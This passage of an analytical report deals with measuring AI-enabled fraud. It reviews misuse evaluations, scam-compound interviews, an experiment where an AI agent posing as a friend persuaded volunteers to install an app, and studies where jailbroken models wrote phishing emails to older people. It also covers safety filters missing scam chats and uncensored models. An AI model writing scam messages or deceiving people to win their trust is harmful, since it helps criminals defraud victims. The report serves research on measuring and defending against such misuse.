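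The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's total as 3,002,712 sexualised images. CCDH found 12,995 in its sample and scaled that count up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Sampling error alone is about 30,000 images either way, so most of the digits in the total are not meaningful, but "about 3 million" is a sound summary if the images were classified correctly.

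CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling error. Classification errors matter even more here, because a model that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would produce 100 false cases in a sample of 20,000. A person therefore needs to check every flag.

Unlike most web data, these estimates have a known total to divide by, so they can show what share of Grok's public images were sexualised, but not how many people appeared in them or what happened to those people afterwards.

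### People and crimes that leave no public record

People who post about AI are not typical of those who use it. Many X users work with AI, and they may be quicker to notice and post about a misbehaving coding agent than a pensioner would be to notice and post about a chatbot's bad advice on a bank transfer. Download records have a similar bias. About half the downloads of action tools came from the United States and only 5% from China, but the data came from a registry with mainly Western users. Automated accounts also distort the counts, since a bot can repeat a story hundreds of times or download a package every hour.

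Successful criminals have good reason to hide. The gang in the bank scam won't post its best scripts, and it may trade tools in private groups that researchers can't or shouldn't enter. A fall in public discussion of a criminal tool could mean that criminals have lost interest in it or that they now discuss it more privately.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of hidden cases from the overlap between two lists. Suppose police records contain 200 AI-assisted scams, a search of public posts finds 100, and 20 appear in both. The police list contains a fifth of the scams found online. If it also contains a fifth of all scams, the total is 200 × 100 / 20 = 1,000. This assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. News coverage breaks that assumption because a famous case tends to appear on both lists. This increases the overlap and makes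 the estimate too low. The method also misses scams that had no chance of appearing on either list.

### Privacy, platform terms and access

Public posts can contain personal data, and European data protection law still applies when researchers copy that data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames, display names and account numbers before reading the posts, and used only language models whose providers don't keep the inputs for training. They reasoned that people had posted to draw attention to a problem. That argument is fair for the person who posted but weaker for anyone else who appears in a screenshot. Removing names may not be enough, because a search engine can often find the author of an exact quotation. Studies of sexual images need further limits. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, never ran the deepfake models they were counting.

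Platforms can also refuse access. X forbids scraping without permission and charges for its official data interface, so a change in price or policy can stop other researchers from repeating a study.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers some legal rights to data. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. There are two routes:

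- For public data, researchers apply to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data, but they can work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university.
- For non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then orders the platform to provide the data. Detailed rules for this route took effect on 29 October 2025. The platform can ask for changes if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

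The first route is only for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights. The second also covers research on measures to reduce those risks.

A legal right doesn't guarantee quick access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual AI images shared without consent, a problem that goes well beyond Grok.

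Article 40 also gives researchers little access to some of the most useful records. It doesn't apply to smaller sites, which can close their data to researchers at any time. It applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service, so researchers usually need a chatbot company's agreement to get its usage logs, which gives the company a say in what they can study and publish.

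## Combining the methods into one judgement

AISI lists several methods for measuring risk but does not say how to combine their results. Researchers can combine them in three ways. In *sequence*, the results of one method shape the design of the next study. In *parallel*, several methods measure the same thing and researchers compare the results. In a *model*, each method supplies a different term of a formula. Large projects often mix these approaches, and each approach has its own strength and typical failure.

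### Sequence and parallel designs

For the bank scam, researchers might first build a threat model and find that AI could help the scammer most in winning the customer's trust. Evaluators then test how well models do this in conversation. If a model does well, researchers run an experiment to see whether it fools volunteers. If it does, analysts search police records and public posts for real cases. This order saves money because researchers pay for an experiment only when cheaper work has given them a reason to run it.

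Schwartz and colleagues propose a similar order. Researchers and the people affected first work out what matters in a particular setting. Researchers then use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find realistic failures. They use field tests to measure how common those failures are in regular use.

Evidence from real use can also improve the tests that come before it. Weidinger and colleagues give an example from medicine, where a US database of incidents with medical devices revealed failures linked to patients' race. Those findings led to new guidelines on who should take part in device trials. In AI, monitoring might show that people often misunderstand and misapply working computer code. Developers should then test whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs.

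A sequence of methods typically fails by carrying early mistakes forward. If the threat model omits AI's ability to recruit people who will lend the gang their bank accounts, researchers won't test for it later. Missed dangers also add up. If elicitation misses 20% of dangerous capabilities and the trial misses 20% of the rest, the sequence catches only 64%. Later stages can correct a false alarm from the first stage but not a danger it missed, because researchers stop testing capabilities that appear harmless. In the early stages, researchers should therefore let doubtful cases through, and they should occasionally run a trial on a capability that looked harmless.

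In a parallel design, three teams might each estimate how much AI raises the scam's success rate. One could run an experiment, another could compare bank records from before and after a model's release, and the third could interview offenders. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) describes choosing complementary approaches in advance, running them at the same time and interpreting the results together. A parallel design is useful because disagreement between the results can expose a mistake that no team would have noticed alone.

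Triangulation typically fails through false agreement, which happens when the methods share an error or measure different things. For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues recommend triangulating how accurate an AI system's statements are, how much people believe them and how far they spread. These are separate quantities, so none can confirm another, and they are better treated as terms in a model.

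### A worked estimate of harm

A model produces an estimate of the harm itself. Suppose that without AI, gangs attempt the bank scam 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed and the average loss is £8,000. The expected harm is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times £8{,}000 = £800{,}000$$

If AI raises the success rate to 1.5%, harm rises to £1.2 million. If attempts also double, it reaches £2.4 million.

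AI has then added £1.6 million. The higher success rate alone would have added £400,000, and the extra attempts alone £800,000. The remaining £400,000 arises only because the extra attempts also succeed more often, so it can't be attributed to either change alone. Two teams that each studied one change and summed their results would get only £1.2 million.

Researchers would take the number of attempts from web data and usage logs, the success rate from a usage experiment, and the average loss from victims' reports and bank records.

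The 1.5% can't come directly from the experiment, because volunteers in a study don't behave like bank customers. Suppose that 20% of volunteers fall for the scam without AI and 30% with it. If the analyst assumes that the ratio between those rates is the same for customers, the real rate of 1% becomes 1.5%. If the odds ratio is the same instead, the real rate becomes 1.7%, and the harm with doubled attempts is £2.7 million. Adding the difference of 10 percentage points to the real rate would give an implausible 11%. The experiment can't show whether the ratio or the odds ratio is the right one to use, so the analyst should state which they chose.

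None of the terms is known exactly, so the next table gives each a plausible range and shows how the £2.4 million changes when only that term varies.

| Term | Main source | Best estimate | Range | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Web data, usage logs | 20,000 | 10,000–40,000 | £1.2m–£4.8m |
| Success rate | Usage experiment, elicitation | 1.5% | 1.2%–1.875% | £1.9m–£3.0m |
| Average loss | Victims' reports, bank records | £8,000 | £6,400–£10,000 | £1.9m–£3.0m |

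Multiplying the three lowest values gives £0.8 million, and multiplying the three highest gives £7.5 million. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, since all three are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. Each range here is the best estimate divided and multiplied by a factor, which is 2 for attempts and 1.25 for the other terms. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor *F* is given by

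$$(\ln F)^2 = (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 1.25)^2 + (\ln 1.25)^2 \approx 0.58$$

so *F* is about 2.1 and the harm lies between £1.1 million and £5.1 million. Attempts contribute 0.48 of the 0.58, or 83% of the uncertainty.

Researchers should use these ranges to decide what to measure next. An experiment that removed all doubt about the success rate would narrow the estimate only to £1.2–5.0 million. Better usage data that narrowed the range for attempts to 14,000–28,000 would narrow the estimate to £1.5–3.8 million. With these invented numbers, access to a company's logs would reduce the uncertainty more than a larger trial would. For a harm whose victims rarely report what they lost, the average loss might be the most important thing to measure.

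The amount that AI added is less certain than the total. Subtracting the original £800,000 leaves between £0.3 million and £4.3 million, so the top of the range is about 14 times the bottom. The real uncertainty is wider still, because the calculation assumes that the total without AI would have been exactly £800,000.

The terms may also be linked, because gangs probably try more often when more of their attempts succeed. If attempts and success rose and fell together exactly, the range for total harm would widen to £0.9–6.2 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* deals with part of this problem by taking all the estimates in each simulated case from the same expert. If that expert is pessimistic about several terms, the total reflects their combined effect.

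The typical failure of a model is that a weak input looks just like a strong one. The same study considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept only two, often rejecting the others because they used multiple-choice questions or a language model as the grader. Neither of the two tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information, so estimates for steps that depend on manipulation rest on scores for breaking into software. The final figure doesn't show where these estimates came from, so the analyst should publish the source and quality of every term in the formula beside the total.

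### Why agreement counts as evidence

The argument for parallel designs is that several methods rarely produce the same wrong answer unless they share a source of error. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) gave the classic statement of this argument in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every test score as depending on both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method it uses. Two questionnaires may give similar results only because some people tick "agree" whatever the question. To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

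A 1934 study measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The classmates seem to have rated the children they liked highly on every trait. Someone who saw only the 0.74 correlation might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

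An overreliance questionnaire would fail the same check if its scores correlated strongly with scores on a trust questionnaire but only weakly with how often the same people accept wrong advice.

Epidemiologists apply similar reasoning to causes. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) define triangulation as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. They ask researchers to state each bias and, where possible, its expected direction. The evidence is strongest when the biases run in opposite directions. A trial that gives participants a carefully tuned model probably overstates what AI adds for an ordinary gang, whereas police records probably understate it because victims often can't recognise AI. If both show an increase, neither bias can explain the agreement.

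Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that each of three methods detects a real increase in scams 80% of the time, and reports an increase 20% of the time when there is none. If the initial probability of an increase is 50%, one positive result raises it to 80%, and three independent positive results raise it to 98%. If all three results depend on the same assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 80%. If there is a 50% chance that they share this dependence, the probability is 86%, so most of the benefit of the second and third results is lost.

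### Testing the premises

The argument needs three premises: the methods measure the same concept, their errors are independent, and researchers would have reported any disagreement.

Studies often measure different things without anyone noticing, because they use the same word for them. For example, a capability test might measure the quality of scam scripts, an experiment how many people reply, and a count of posts how much the public discusses scams. Each could show an increase in "AI-enabled fraud" while losses stay level. Researchers can check for this by writing down the exact quantity each study estimates and its unit. If the units differ, the results may fit together in a model, but they don't confirm one another.

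Independence is a matter of degree, as Campbell and Fiske put it. Studies that look different can still share an error if they are based on the same threat model. Suppose the threat model wrongly assumes that poor writing holds gangs back. Evaluators then test how well models write, experimenters test whether volunteers answer the messages, and analysts search the web for messages that look machine-made. All three find a large effect of AI. But if the real obstacle is finding accounts to receive the money, losses may not have changed, and nobody could have learned this from the three studies. Using the same language model to grade the scripts and classify the posts would create another shared error.

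Lawlor and colleagues give a medical example of different study designs sharing a bias. Statins lower cholesterol, and so do certain genetic variants that act on the same biological pathway. If that pathway also affects the heart in some other way, a drug trial and a genetic study will both give biased estimates of the effect of cholesterol. They also do not count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, since all of them use the same faulty measurements.

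One remedy is to have a separate team start from victims' losses and trace their causes without seeing the original threat model. Another is a *negative control*, a comparison in which the method should find no effect. Researchers could apply the same before-and-after analysis to a crime that chatbots can hardly affect, such as the theft of parcels from doorsteps. If the analysis shows a similar "AI effect" there, something other than AI is probably responsible for both results.

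The premise about reporting is the hardest for an outsider to check. Suppose AI has no effect on a crime, and a team tries five independent methods, each with a 20% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least two find an effect is 26%. If two do and the team publishes only those, readers may think the chance of both being false positives was 4%. The team can prevent this by announcing the full list of methods beforehand and publishing every result.

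Some philosophers doubt the argument even when its premises look sound. According to *Against methodological gambling*, formal models of how evidence should change beliefs show that more varied evidence doesn't always give better support. One reason is that consistent results can also increase confidence in the method that produced them. If an unreliable method would give more or less random answers, a second matching result from the same method may be worth more than one from a new, untested method. So repeating a good trial may be better than adding a poor search of social media for the sake of variety. But repetition can't reveal an error built into the trial's design, so a different method is still needed.

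### Diagnosing disagreement

Results that seem to conflict are harder to combine than results that agree, and researchers should check that they really differ before looking for an explanation. Suppose a company finds that a model raises a scam's success rate by 8 percentage points, give or take 7, while a university finds a rise of 4, give or take 7. The company may report an effect and the university none, because only the 8-point rise is statistically significant. But the gap between the two results is 4 points, give or take 10, which chance could easily produce.

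If the gap is larger than that, researchers can compare the studies in this order:

1. **Concept.** The company may have counted every volunteer who replied, and the university only those who gave up a security code.
2. **Population.** The company may have recruited experienced salespeople to play the scammers, and the university students. The volunteers playing the customers may differ too.
3. **Model version.** The studies may have used different releases, or the same release with and without its safeguards.
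4. **Elicitation effort.** The company may have spent weeks improving its prompts, while the students wrote their own.
5. **Comparison condition.** The company's comparison group may have had nothing to work from, while the university's had web search and an old script.

Concept comes first because if the studies measured different things, there is no disagreement to explain. Population and version are usually documented. Differences in elicitation and comparison conditions take longer to find and may require a new experiment.

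Even a change of answer format can alter what a test measures. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology troubleshooting test. When OpenAI asked its models to pick a single correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later asked them to identify every correct answer, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have been near the point where it could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

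Differences in length of exposure can also explain why methods disagree. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three kinds of study of blood pressure and heart disease, all of which found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk. Genetic studies found the largest effect and drug trials the smallest. The known biases couldn't explain this, since they would have exaggerated the effect in the drug trials and left the genetic results about right. But the trials had followed people for less than five years on average, while genetic variants act for a lifetime. Once the researchers took duration into account, the results were broadly consistent. A one-hour experiment with a chatbot and a survey of people who have used one for a year could differ for the same reason.

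If no check explains the gap, the best next step is a study that changes one feature at a time, such as giving both comparison conditions to the same kind of participant. The rival teams could design it together (*adversarial collaboration*) and agree beforehand which result would count against each team's view. Until then, they should report both results and widen the range in the model. They shouldn't average the results if one describes a skilled gang and the other a beginner, because the average may not apply to anyone.

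### Are purpose-built methods too flexible, slow and costly?

If researchers design a new test for each harm and each year, their results will be hard to compare, because a higher score may reflect a different test rather than a more dangerous model. They can reduce this problem by including some of the same tasks in each test. For example, if the success rate on a yearly scam test rises from 40% to 55% but stays at 30% on the tasks that appear in both years, the new tasks were probably easier than the ones they replaced.

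Shared tasks become less useful over time, however, because models may be trained on any that become public, and a task that every model can do no longer distinguishes between them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department, recommends withholding a large part of a test set and using it to check for such training. ISED also warns that overly rigid standards encourage developers to tailor their models to the test. A reasonable compromise is to combine a small core of shared tasks with tasks designed for the particular harm.

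Fixed model versions help in a similar way. If a trial includes both last year's model and this year's, researchers can compare them under identical conditions. Companies withdraw old models, so a model with downloadable weights makes a better long-term reference. Since that model doesn't change, any rise in its performance from year to year would show how much users, prompts and tools have improved.

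A more serious objection is that anyone free to design a study can design it to produce a convenient result. A company could choose a weak model version, an easy comparison or an outcome that rarely changes. *Preregistration*, in which researchers file their design and planned analysis with a credible third party before they see any results, prevents them from changing the plan to suit the data, but the original plan can still be bad. Preregistration works best when researchers also specify which results would change the conclusion, and when someone without a stake in the answer has reviewed the plan.

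Reporting standards let outsiders see which choices a company made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI companies report benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. A company should name the threat model, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods and the human comparison group. It should also state what evidence would have falsified its conclusion, whether it registered this in advance, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see and vouch for it. The criteria largely cover the facts that researchers need to diagnose a disagreement.

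Company reports still fell short in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed then available. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria they tallied. None gave full details of elicitation or a concrete description of what would have falsified its conclusions. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made its scores hard to interpret. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

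STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a candid account of a poor evaluation can earn full marks. It also applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity, but experiments with people need further criteria.

The objection about cost and delay is correct for many decisions. The cyber risk model took weeks or months of experts' time for a single scenario, and a company about to release a product may not wait that long. But researchers don't have to study every term with equal care. The cyber modellers skipped any step where attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Even perfect help with such a step could raise the overall success rate by at most 18%, because 1/0.85 is about 1.18. If only 10% of attackers succeed at a step, help with it could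 raise the overall rate as much as tenfold, so an expensive trial may be worth the wait.

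## Fraud as a test of combined measurement

Between November 2025 and February 2026, three studies of AI and fraud measured different parts of the crime and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Two researchers reported that phishing emails written by AI fooled 11% of a group of older volunteers. A second team found that people trusted an AI posing as a new friend more than they trusted a human doing the same. AISI then concluded that language models give fraudsters "relatively minimal uplift" by providing information. None of the studies measured how much money AI has helped criminals steal.

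### What models tell an offender

AISI's study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, covered romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. In a romance scam, the criminal poses as a romantic partner and eventually claims to need money. In CEO impersonation, an employee receives an urgent payment order that seems to come from the boss. For each crime, the researchers imagined three types of offender: someone with few technical skills, someone who knows programming or computer security, and an organised group.

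They then divided the crimes into six stages, much like a crime script:

1. Planning and preparation
2. Gathering information about targets
3. Faking identities, websites or documents
4. Contacting and deceiving the victim
5. Avoiding detection
6. Reaching more victims

Experts from law enforcement and government checked the stages, scenarios, requests and scoring rules. Each test was a long-form task of 12 linked requests, two for each stage. Some versions stated a criminal purpose and others disguised it. AISI ran 1,674 of these tasks on 14 models with various settings. This made 20,088 evaluations, each repeated five times.

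An autograder that AISI had compared with expert graders scored every answer on two six-point scales. *Actionability* measures how close the answer comes to something a criminal could use immediately, and *information access* measures how much it improves on a web search.

| Score | Actionability | Share | Information access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or basic search results | 67.5% |
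| 3 | Draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or better | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or better | 7.5% |

The table supports AISI's conclusion for actionability better than for information access. By the study's definitions, almost a third of the answers were more useful than a web search, though most of those were only better organised.

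The averages also depend on which models AISI chose. More than half of the settings it tested were versions of Claude with different amounts of reasoning, whereas a criminal would use whichever model helped most. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards. These two models scored 4 or higher on actionability in 22.5% of answers.

The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, goes further. It attributes the risk to missing safeguards rather than to capability, and the most harmful answers almost entirely to open models with weakened or no safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the study's figures. About 22.5% of the uncensored models' answers scored 4 or higher on actionability, but these models gave only about 6% of all answers, so they account for roughly a quarter of the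 answers that scored that high. Both uncensored models were also fairly small, and AISI didn't test a leading model without its safeguards, so the study can't show how much such a model would help.

The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It covered only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images or video. AISI tried only simple ways around refusals, although its staff had by then found much stronger ones for every system they had tested. The requests were fixed in advance, so the "offender" never responded to what the model had just written. The information scale's baseline was what experts judged a web search would have found. Nobody ran the searches, and real ones might have done better or worse.

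AISI's margin of 0.2 percentage points around the 88.5% is based on many repeats of the same 216 requests, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

### Doing the scammers' work

Large gangs may need little advice. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that already have scripts, training courses and personnel departments. The compounds run "romance-baiting" scams, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment.

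Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them forced into the work by traffickers, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% found targets and gained their trust through scripted conversations. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, and ran the operation. These percentages describe only one workplace, while the researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites.

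All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said staff used ChatGPT every day. Staff usually used it to translate and polish messages and to draft replies. None of the insiders reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That may change as prices fall and police raid more compounds.

Even if AI took over all the scripted conversation, the gang would still need skilled people to extract the money. If it kept the same number of staff and trained all of them for the jobs that 13% do now, it could handle about 7.7 times as many victims (1/0.13). A gang that couldn't find or train those people would save on labour without necessarily stealing much more.

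OpenAI's reports show a similar division of labour. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes criminals adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist handled the first contact, and human operators using ChatGPT took over later. In a second case, a gang offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams, and mostly used ChatGPT for translation.

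OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members also used ChatGPT for office work, including records of workers' debts and fines.

These reports are good evidence of how some gangs use AI, but poor evidence of how much they steal with it. OpenAI describes only the gangs it catches, and its estimates of scale come mainly from what the scammers typed. OpenAI wrote in one passage of the February report that the romance scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but in another that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time. Many of those targets may have lost nothing. OpenAI couldn't verify the scammers' claims, and workers with quotas have a reason to exaggerate.

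### A seven-day friendship and a harmless app

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the trust-building work by recruiting volunteers for what they described as a study of online relationships. Each participant texted with two partners for seven days. Both seemed to be people, but one was an AI agent. The researchers based both partners' plans on real scam scripts and kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

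Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) did what the AI asked and 18% (about four) did what the human asked. They also reported trusting the AI more than the human (*p* = 0.007).

The result for trust is fairly strong for such a small study, but the result for compliance is weaker than it looks. Every participant received both requests, so the strength of the compliance evidence depends on how many people agreed to both, which can't be determined from the percentages. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That rises to about 7% if only three of them did and about 18% if none did.

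The requests also differed in that the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. Another ten people left the study early for lack of time or interest. Real targets also lose interest, and if all ten are counted as refusals, the rates fall to about 31% and 13%.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger motives, so the experiment probably understates what a gang's workers can do. AI's advantage over real scammers would then be smaller than it was here. Participants sent the AI 70–80% of their messages, so it may also have done well because it was more attentive. That attentiveness would still be useful to a gang whose workers each manage dozens of conversations.

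Installing a free app is very different from handing over savings. The participants knew that a university was running the study, which gave them a reason to think the app was safe, and they could delete it afterwards. They had also agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. The experiment therefore covers one step in the middle of the scam and leaves out the opening, when many targets drop out, and the end, when victims lose money.

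Gressel and colleagues also tested whether three safety filters would detect such conversations, and report a detection rate of 0%. One filter flagged 18.8% of the 250 test conversations, but the researchers counted every flag as a false alarm because they found that the filter had reacted to innocent remarks. The filters examined one message at a time, and two of them look mainly for abusive language. The third caught 98% of fake tax demands, which contain open threats. A language model wrote all the test conversations, so the exact rates may not hold for real ones.

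The failure is still easy to believe, because a kind message from a scammer can be identical to one from a friend. A company that examines a whole account may find clearer evidence. For example, one ChatGPT user in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

### Who clicks, and compared with what

The third study measured how easily people fall for AI-written messages. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) first sent each of six models 40 requests for scam messages. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with one or more types of request at least 70% of the time.

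The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study of email behaviour. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 18%. The rate per email was lower, at 4.5%, because most people received more than one.

The 12 people the paper describes as "compromised" had only opened a web page, which told them about the study. A real phisher would still have had to persuade them to enter a password or make a payment. Heiding and Lermen think the true danger is greater than their result suggests, because people who know they are in a study of emails may be more careful. That is plausible, although some volunteers may have trusted the messages more because they were expecting emails from researchers.

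None of this measures uplift, because the researchers sent no comparison emails. The study estimates the success rate with AI (*p*₁) but not without it (*p*₀). If ordinary scam emails would have fooled 3% of these volunteers, AI added eight percentage points. If emails written by a skilled human would have fooled 15%, AI did worse than the human. This doesn't affect the study's other finding, that several models would write such emails when asked.

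An earlier trial did have comparison groups. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 101 people, mostly students and others with university ties, to receive one of four kinds of email.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Existing spam, lightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
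| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

AI's uplift was therefore 42 percentage points compared with ordinary spam and zero compared with experts. A beginner might gain something closer to the first figure, and a gang with good writers something closer to the second.

With about 25 people in each group, the trial couldn't establish that AI was as good as the experts, because the margin of error on that comparison is about 28 points either way. The emails also differed in how personalized they were. The AI had searched the web for each person's interests and recent work, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. A gang could pay people to do the same research, but that would cost far more than using AI. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the number of targets is large.

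The fall from 54% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 does not show that AI-written phishing has become less effective, because the first trial sent highly personal emails to a mainly university audience and the second sent general templates to older people. The 2024 models are also long out of date, so the 2024 trial is now more useful for its design than for its numbers.

### Why the results don't contradict one another

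The four studies inform different parts of the expected-harm formula, which multiplies attempts (*N*), success rate (*p*) and average loss (*L*).

| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Multi-Turn Framework* | Information that models give offenders | Experts' idea of a web search | How many people could attempt fraud, and how well |
| Gressel and colleagues | AI doing the work of gaining trust | Briefly trained people | The cost of an attempt, and one step of *p* |
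| Heiding and Lermen | Older people's clicks on AI-written emails | None | One step of *p*₁ |
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicks on AI-written and other emails | Ordinary spam and expert emails | One step of *p*₁ and *p*₀ |

A model can give poor advice on how to run a romance scam and still be good at talking to the victim. AISI's result matters most for beginners, who have no script to follow. It is some evidence that the safeguarded models of 2025 weren't turning many of them into competent fraudsters by advising them. It is much weaker evidence about organised gangs, because they already know how to commit the crime and need people who can write to strangers all day in several languages.

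The safeguards that lowered the scores in AISI's study may therefore do little to stop the most common use of AI in the compounds. A request to translate a friendly message gives a model no reason to refuse. AISI could test this kind of help directly by having people hold harmless conversations in a language they don't know, using either a chatbot or an ordinary translation program.

The click studies cover a later stage of the crime and a different group of people. They show that some recipients respond to AI-written messages, whether or not the model that wrote them could also have planned the fraud.

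### What the fraud figures add

Official figures measure the money lost to fraud, and none of the four studies does. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts payment fraud losses at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4% from 2024. The report includes categories close to AISI's three crimes, as well as the scam in which criminals pose as a bank or the police. The average losses here are total losses divided by the number of cases.

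| Fraud | Cases, 2025 | Change in cases | Average loss | Change in average loss | Total loss | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam | 6,335 | +22% | £6,200 | +1% | £39.2m | +23% |
| CEO scam | 197 | −29% | £28,400 | −34% | £5.6m | −53% |
| Card ID theft | 103,171 | −11% | £520 | −2% | £54.0m | −12% |
| Bank or police impersonation | 6,016 | −23% | £9,200 | +6% | £55.5m | −18% |

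Romance scams reached a record in 2025, and almost all of the increase came from more cases. This is consistent with AI letting gangs hold more conversations. But victims can take years to realise that a partner was fake, and UK Finance counts a case only once a bank has confirmed it, so many of the 2025 cases probably began earlier, when scammers used AI less.

CEO scams show the risk of predicting losses from a capability test. In AISI's study, models helped most with CEO scams, yet losses from these scams fell by more than half. Better defences may explain part of the difference. A check that the name matches the account can expose a CEO scam, because the victim means to pay a genuine company or colleague. In a romance scam, the victim is often paying exactly the person they intend to pay, and may ignore a warning. The figures can't show whether losses to CEO scams would have fallen even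 further without AI.

The totals also depend on the source. AISI's study cites a police figure of £106 million for a year of romance fraud in the UK, roughly three times the bank figure for 2024. The bank figure covers only transfers that victims authorised, which may explain much of the gap. American figures use different categories. According to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, business email compromise cost $3 billion in 2025. That category is much broader than CEO scams. UK Finance counts a related crime, redirected invoices, separately.

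UK Finance has comparable figures for these scams back to 2020, but its tables don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. The FBI has recorded AI use only since 2025, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

The FBI's data do provide some evidence about *L*. PPC Land reports that people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the complaints involving AI and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. If AI helped scammers reach more older people, losses could rise sharply even if the number of victims stayed the same. Heiding and Lermen had good reason to study this group, but they had no younger volunteers, so they couldn't show whether age makes people more likely to click.

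### The unmeasured number of attempts

The largest gap is in *N*, the number of scams that criminals attempt with AI. Bank figures leave out failed attempts, so they show only the product of *N* and the success rate, *p*. The 6,335 romance cases could have come from 63,350 attempts with a 10% success rate or 6.3 million with a 0.1% success rate.

This is a serious gap because AI's main effect may well be on *N*. A gang that automates its conversations can approach more people even if the AI is no more persuasive than its workers. An experiment that compares one AI conversation with one human conversation can't detect this increase, however many participants it has.

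There is some evidence that attempts are rising. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the security company BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Across UK Finance's members, the number of cases in which victims authorised the payment rose by only 7%. If both figures described the same customers, the success rate would have fallen by about a third:

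$$\frac{1.07}{1.62} \approx 0.66$$

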